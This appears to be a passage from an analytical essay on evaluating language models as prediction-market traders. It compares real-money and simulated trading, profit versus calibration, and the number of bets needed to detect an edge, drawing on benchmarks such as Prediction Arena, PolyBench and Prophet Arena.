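None of these models had real money at stake. They answered questions, bet points or imaginary dollars, or made decisions about patients they weren't treating. The tests also left out most of the complications of live trading, including open positions, plans to resell, rejected orders and a scaffold that changes what the model sees. The percentages therefore can't be applied directly to a Kalshi account.

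An analyst could use the reasoning saved in Prediction Arena to count how often each model bet on the side that its stated probability favoured, after fees. The probability and the order come from the same run, so differences between runs couldn't cause a mismatch. The analyst could then check whether, among contracts with similar prices and stated probabilities, those the model bought paid out more often than those it declined. This requires stated probabilities for the declined contracts, which may be scarce if the models mostly wrote down a probability when they were about to trade.

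Bets can be compared with what a model says only if the model states probabilities of a definite event, which rules out confidence scores like those in Alpha Arena. The comparison would also be uninformative for an agent that bets by rule, such as Raven-Agent, because a programmer made its bets match its probabilities.

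## What real money and realised profit add

An agent that orders a hundred Yes contracts at 60 cents on Kalshi gets them only if other traders will sell at that price. Paper trading uses real market prices but simulated money, and a program can fill the order even if no one will sell. Live accounts cost much more to run, so it matters what real money adds.

Real-money traders pay trading costs. If buyers offer 49 cents for a contract, sellers ask 51 and the fee is 2 cents, a trader who buys at once pays 3 cents more than the midpoint. A simulation can also include these costs and the limited supply of contracts. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) recorded the offers on Polymarket and filled each simulated order from the cheapest offer upwards. Only two of the seven models made a profit. Those two kept their returns on bets of up to $100, but the returns shrank sharply as bets approached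 $1,000, because the orders used up the cheap offers.

Competing traders are harder to simulate. Suppose sellers ask 60 cents for a large number of contracts, half with a 66% chance of paying $1 and half with a 54% chance. In a simulation, a model that can't tell them apart buys both kinds and breaks even on average before fees. On a live exchange, faster or better-informed traders may buy the 66% contracts first, leaving the model with the others, which lose 6 cents each on average. A simulation that fills every order at the price from the start of the model's turn misses this loss.

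Real-money trading and paper trading on live prices both guarantee that the model didn't see the outcomes during training, so this isn't a reason to use real money. Only in tests on past prices could the model have seen the outcomes, and even there memory doesn't always help. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna remembered the markets of 2022 but didn't profit from it.

### Does the model have anything to lose?

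De Finetti wanted stakes large enough to make the bettor think, but language models have traded real money without facing any consequences for their losses. When Claude Opus 4.5 lost $2,591 on Kalshi, the people who had funded its account bore the loss. In DX Terminal Pro, a platform that Barton and colleagues also studied, users funded 3,505 accounts and bore the losses. In each account, a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3 traded real ether in a market of 12 small cryptocurrencies for 21 days.

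This may not matter if the models do as they are told. Prediction Arena instructed its models to maximise profit. A model that follows this instruction places the orders it expects to make money, so its orders depend on its probabilities, just as they would for a trader who wanted to be rich. Fund managers invest other people's savings, and observers still infer from their purchases what they expect to happen.

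Experiments without money give this view some support. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the strongest models bet points rather than money, yet one hidden number predicted most of their choices. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measured how closely models' choices fitted a stable set of preferences, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's score for risky choices by only 0.004.

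A fund manager can lose a bonus or a job over bad trades, but a model's run typically ends long before the contract settles, and later runs aren't penalised for its mistakes. Without a penalty, a model could follow the instruction superficially by writing what a trader in a novel might write, such as a confident rationale and a bold order. Its bets would then reflect how such characters usually talk, and might have little to do with how likely the event is.

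Using real dollars doesn't settle this disagreement. If the instruction is enough, simulated dollars work just as well, and if a bettor must have something to lose, real dollars don't help because they aren't the model's. A better test is whether the model's orders change as they should when the price or the evidence changes, which a tester can check with either kind of money.

Real money could still matter if a model behaves differently when it thinks the money is real. People tend to become more cautious when the stakes are real. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that merely describing consequences makes most models more cautious too. They offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and looked for the sure amount at which each model stopped gambling. For Claude Opus 5,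 that amount was about 9.1 tokens when it chose for itself and about 8.0 when it chose on behalf of a human, so it gave up more of the gamble's average value for certainty when choosing for the human.

The tokens were worth nothing in these first rounds. The researchers then told the models that the tokens would determine how much computing power an AI received, how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpfulness, or how many dollars a person received. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 moved choices towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 didn't respond to any of these consequences.

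The size of the stakes also mattered. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value for a guaranteed payoff when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, raising the stakes made a Qwen model's choices less consistent.

Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the rewards, so their experiment tests the effect of describing rewards rather than of believing the money is real. Their models could also only accept or reject a gamble of fixed size, whereas a more cautious model on an exchange could buy fewer of the same contracts. Telling a model that its money is real might therefore change the size of its bets more than their direction.

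### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have told the same trading model that its money was real in one condition and simulated in the other. Even the live contests may not have told their models that the money was real. Zhang and colleagues describe Prediction Arena's prompt in some detail but don't mention whether the models knew this.

Prediction Arena included both real-money and simulated accounts. From March 6 to 9, 2026, four newer models traded with simulated money while the original six were finishing their live runs.

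| Paper-trading model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | +1.22% | 1 | −0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | −0.11% | 59 | −10.06% |
| GLM-5 | 12 | −4.09% | 4 | +0.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.00% | 76 | +6.02% |

Opus 4.6 lost 10% of its simulated money on Polymarket in three days, while Opus 4.5 lost under 3% of its real money there in four weeks. This doesn't show that Claude is more reckless with simulated money, because the two models are different. The paper-trading program also filled every order, and a model trading real money might not have been able to make the same trades.

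The Kalshi results are also hard to compare. The paper-trading accounts lost an average of 0.7% in three days. The live accounts lost 24% in 57 days, or about 1.3% every three days. The gap could come from whether the money was real, the newer models, the guaranteed fills or three favourable days. It could also be chance, because the four paper-trading models had only 15 settled Kalshi positions between them. Zhang and colleagues warn that ordinary market movements could explain a difference of 5% over such a short period.

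A proper test of whether real money changes a model's behaviour would be fairly simple. Given identical prompts, a model is equally likely to write any particular order whether the account is real or simulated. Real money can therefore change its behaviour only through the information the scaffold gives it, including reports of refused orders. A tester could randomly assign several hundred decisions to real or simulated accounts, state the account type truthfully in each prompt, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. The comparison should use the orders the model writes, because completed trades also depend on the exchange.

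If the model ordered fewer contracts with real money but stopped buying at the same price, being told that the money was real would probably have made it more cautious. A change in its stated probability would be more surprising, because tomorrow's temperature doesn't depend on whose money is at risk.

### Play money in human markets

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites on which people traded contracts on American football. TradeSports used real money and NewsFutures used play money. For 208 games between September and December 2003, the paper took each site's last price before noon on game day as that site's forecast.

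The two sites were almost equally accurate. TradeSports prices gave favourites an average 65.1% chance of winning, and 65.9% of them won. On NewsFutures the figures were 65.6% and 66.8%. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks the play-money site was 11th and the real-money site 12th.

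Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of real money may have cancelled each other out. It gives traders a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who are already rich. In a play-money market, traders can build a fortune only by predicting successfully, and some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

This result is a good reason to doubt that honest forecasts require real money, but it is weak evidence on whether models behave differently with it. The study compares market prices, each of which combines many people's views, rather than one trader's choices with real money and with play money. The play-money traders also had something to gain. Those with the most play money could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, and many traders presumably enjoyed football and wanted to beat their rivals.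 The researchers note that football fans already have plenty of reasons to follow the news. A language model has none of these motives unless its instructions or training supply something similar.

### Good credences that lose money

Profit is weak evidence about credences, although it is the most widely quoted result of the live contests. A model that takes its credences from accurate and coherent market prices is calibrated and coherent. Such a model should not trade, and if it does, it loses the cost of every trade, which was 3 cents in the opening example.

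In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues scored forecasts and also calculated what each forecaster would have earned from hypothetical $1 bets on every contract, always taking the side with the higher expected payout according to its own probabilities. A payout of $1 per dollar bet means breaking even. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better.

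| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Payout per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |

The program that repeated the market's probabilities lost about 10 cents per dollar. By its own estimates, Yes and No were equally good value, so it had no edge to cover the cost of trading. (The rule breaks such ties by buying Yes, which may have added to the loss.)

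GPT-5 had the best forecasts and the best return, but it still lost almost 6 cents per dollar. All five models were better calibrated than the market, but none broke even. This was partly because they had to bet on every contract, including the majority that a sensible bettor would have declined.

A more accurate forecaster can also make less money than a less accurate one. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60% and a contract on it costs 50 cents. A forecaster who says 49% buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while one who says 99% buys Yes and gains 10 cents. The first forecast is much closer to the true chance and has a better expected Brier score (0.25 against 0.39, where lower is better), but it loses money because it is below the price and the true chance is above it. The second forecaster's profit depends on making small bets. By Kelly's formula, someone who believed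 the 99% would stake 98% of their money, and a single loss would leave them with 2% of it.

A trader can profit without any credence about the event. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed the trading in four sets of contracts, on bitcoin, the temperature in New York, college football, and professional football. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average, without forecasting the events themselves, made 1.67%. Of its $67 profit, $64 came from the bitcoin contracts. An agent running GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, lost 2.77%, and a program that traded at random lost 0.13%.

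The random program lost less than the model mainly because it traded less. It lost about 6 cents on each of its 83 contracts, while the model lost about 5 cents on each of its 2,077. Comparing only the returns would therefore make the model's forecasts look much worse than random guesses.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the money

In PolyBench, the most accurate model wasn't the most profitable. Cheng and colleagues collected prices, offers and news from Polymarket between February 6 and 12, 2026. Each model could pick a side or skip. The program then placed a simulated bet of $10 times the model's stated confidence, or no bet if that confidence was below 0.6.

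As in Prediction Arena, a win rate is hard to interpret without the prices. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 75.0% of its picks and made 6.2%, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was right on 62.1% and made 17.6%. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 58.0% and lost 17.8%, while Trinity-Large was right on 42.7% and lost 9.2%.

Cheng and colleagues didn't calculate Brier scores, so PolyBench can't show whether better probabilities led to better returns. The models' average confidence was between 0.81 and 0.87, and most of them got a much smaller share of their picks right. If the confidence scores were probabilities, the models were overconfident. But the confidence scores did contain some information, since all seven models did better when they bet in proportion to confidence than when they bet equal amounts.

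*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models two simulated portfolios each, one of US shares and one of ten Polymarket contracts. The models traded at live prices for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. All 21 made money on the shares, between 1.8% and 6.3%, which suggests a rising market more than skill. Only four made a profit on Polymarket, where results ranged from a gain of 20.5% to a loss of 57.6%. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost 33.7% on Polymarket.

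Yu and colleagues compared the models' returns with their scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. The rank correlation was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. Users' votes don't measure forecasting, so the negative correlation is not evidence that good forecasters trade badly. The models sometimes wrote down probabilities (Grok 3 raised its estimate of a ceasefire in Ukraine from 15% to 22% over four days), but the study didn't score their forecasts, so forecasting accuracy can't be compared with returns. All 21 models bet on the same ten contracts, several of them closely related, so a few events could affect the whole ranking.

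One of their tests offers some evidence that the trades responded to current information. When they recalculated the returns as if each model had acted several days late, returns on Polymarket fell by about 2 percentage points. If the models had chosen at random, a delay should have made no systematic difference.

Training a model to predict better can even reduce its profits. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small Qwen model to predict whether bitcoin would rise, fall or stay flat the next day. The training made its predictions more accurate but lowered its returns, in what appears to have been simulated trading. The researchers blame the training goal, which ignored risk and the size of price movements. A trader who gains 0.5% on each of nine days and loses 6% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses money overall.

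AI looks much better in contests that score only forecasts. Metaculus ran a tournament from January 7 to April 15, 2026, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. That period includes all of Prediction Arena's live test. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 1.25 points per question. According to Metaculus, the 95% interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots. In the first quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 17.7 points.

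In the same winter, the ten best of 173 bots on Metaculus almost matched professional forecasters, while six leading models lost between 16% and 31% of their money on Kalshi. These results are compatible. The ten bots were a select group, and they answered different questions from the ones the six models bet on. A bot could also match a team of professionals without beating a market price by more than the cost of trading.

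### How many bets it takes

Even when a model does have an edge, its profits take a long time to show it. A contract near 50 cents pays either $1 or nothing, so the result of one bet has a standard deviation of about 50 cents. The average of n independent bets has a standard error of

0.50/√n

If the model's true edge is 2 cents after fees, its average profit reaches two standard errors when

0.02 = 2 × 0.50/√n

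which gives √n = 50, or n = 2,500. Because of luck, about half of all models with this edge would still fall short after 2,500 bets. For four in five of them to pass, each would need about 5,000.

| True edge after fees | Independent bets needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 cent | 10,000 |
| 2 cents | 2,500 |
| 5 cents | 400 |
| 10 cents | 100 |

Bets that depend on the same event, such as a cold front or an election, each provide less evidence than independent bets. If the bets come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the model needs 7,500 of them to provide as much evidence as 2,500 independent bets.

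The six models in Prediction Arena had about 117 settled positions each. Even if these had all been independent bets at about 50 cents, a model would have needed an average edge of about 9 cents for its result to be two standard errors above zero. Under the same assumptions, an edge of 2 cents would require about 2,500 settled positions. That would take more than three years at the same pace, and developers replace their models much sooner. Running many copies of a model wouldn't help much if they all bet on the same events.

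MiMo's 17.6% profit in PolyBench may also be due to chance. Its average return per trade was only 0.02 times the standard deviation of those returns. Even if all of its roughly 5,100 predictions had led to independent trades, the average would have been only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. Some other models' losses are clearer. Grok 4.1 Fast's ratio was −0.17, so about 140 independent trades would put its average two standard errors below zero.

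Wang found the same problem in share trading, where a year's results from a single run weren't enough to tell most models apart. No run had a significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain. A simple trend-following rule made more than every agent.

Scoring the forecasts doesn't make it easier to prove that a model is better than the market. If a model correctly forecasts 52% whenever the price is 50 cents, its Brier score is better than the market's by an average of only 0.0004, and this difference takes about 10,000 independent events to reach two standard errors. But forecasts put no money at risk, and a model can make them for contracts it wouldn't buy. They can also reveal large errors quickly. If a model forecasts 70% for events that happen 60% of the time, about a hundred independent forecasts are usually enough to detect the error.
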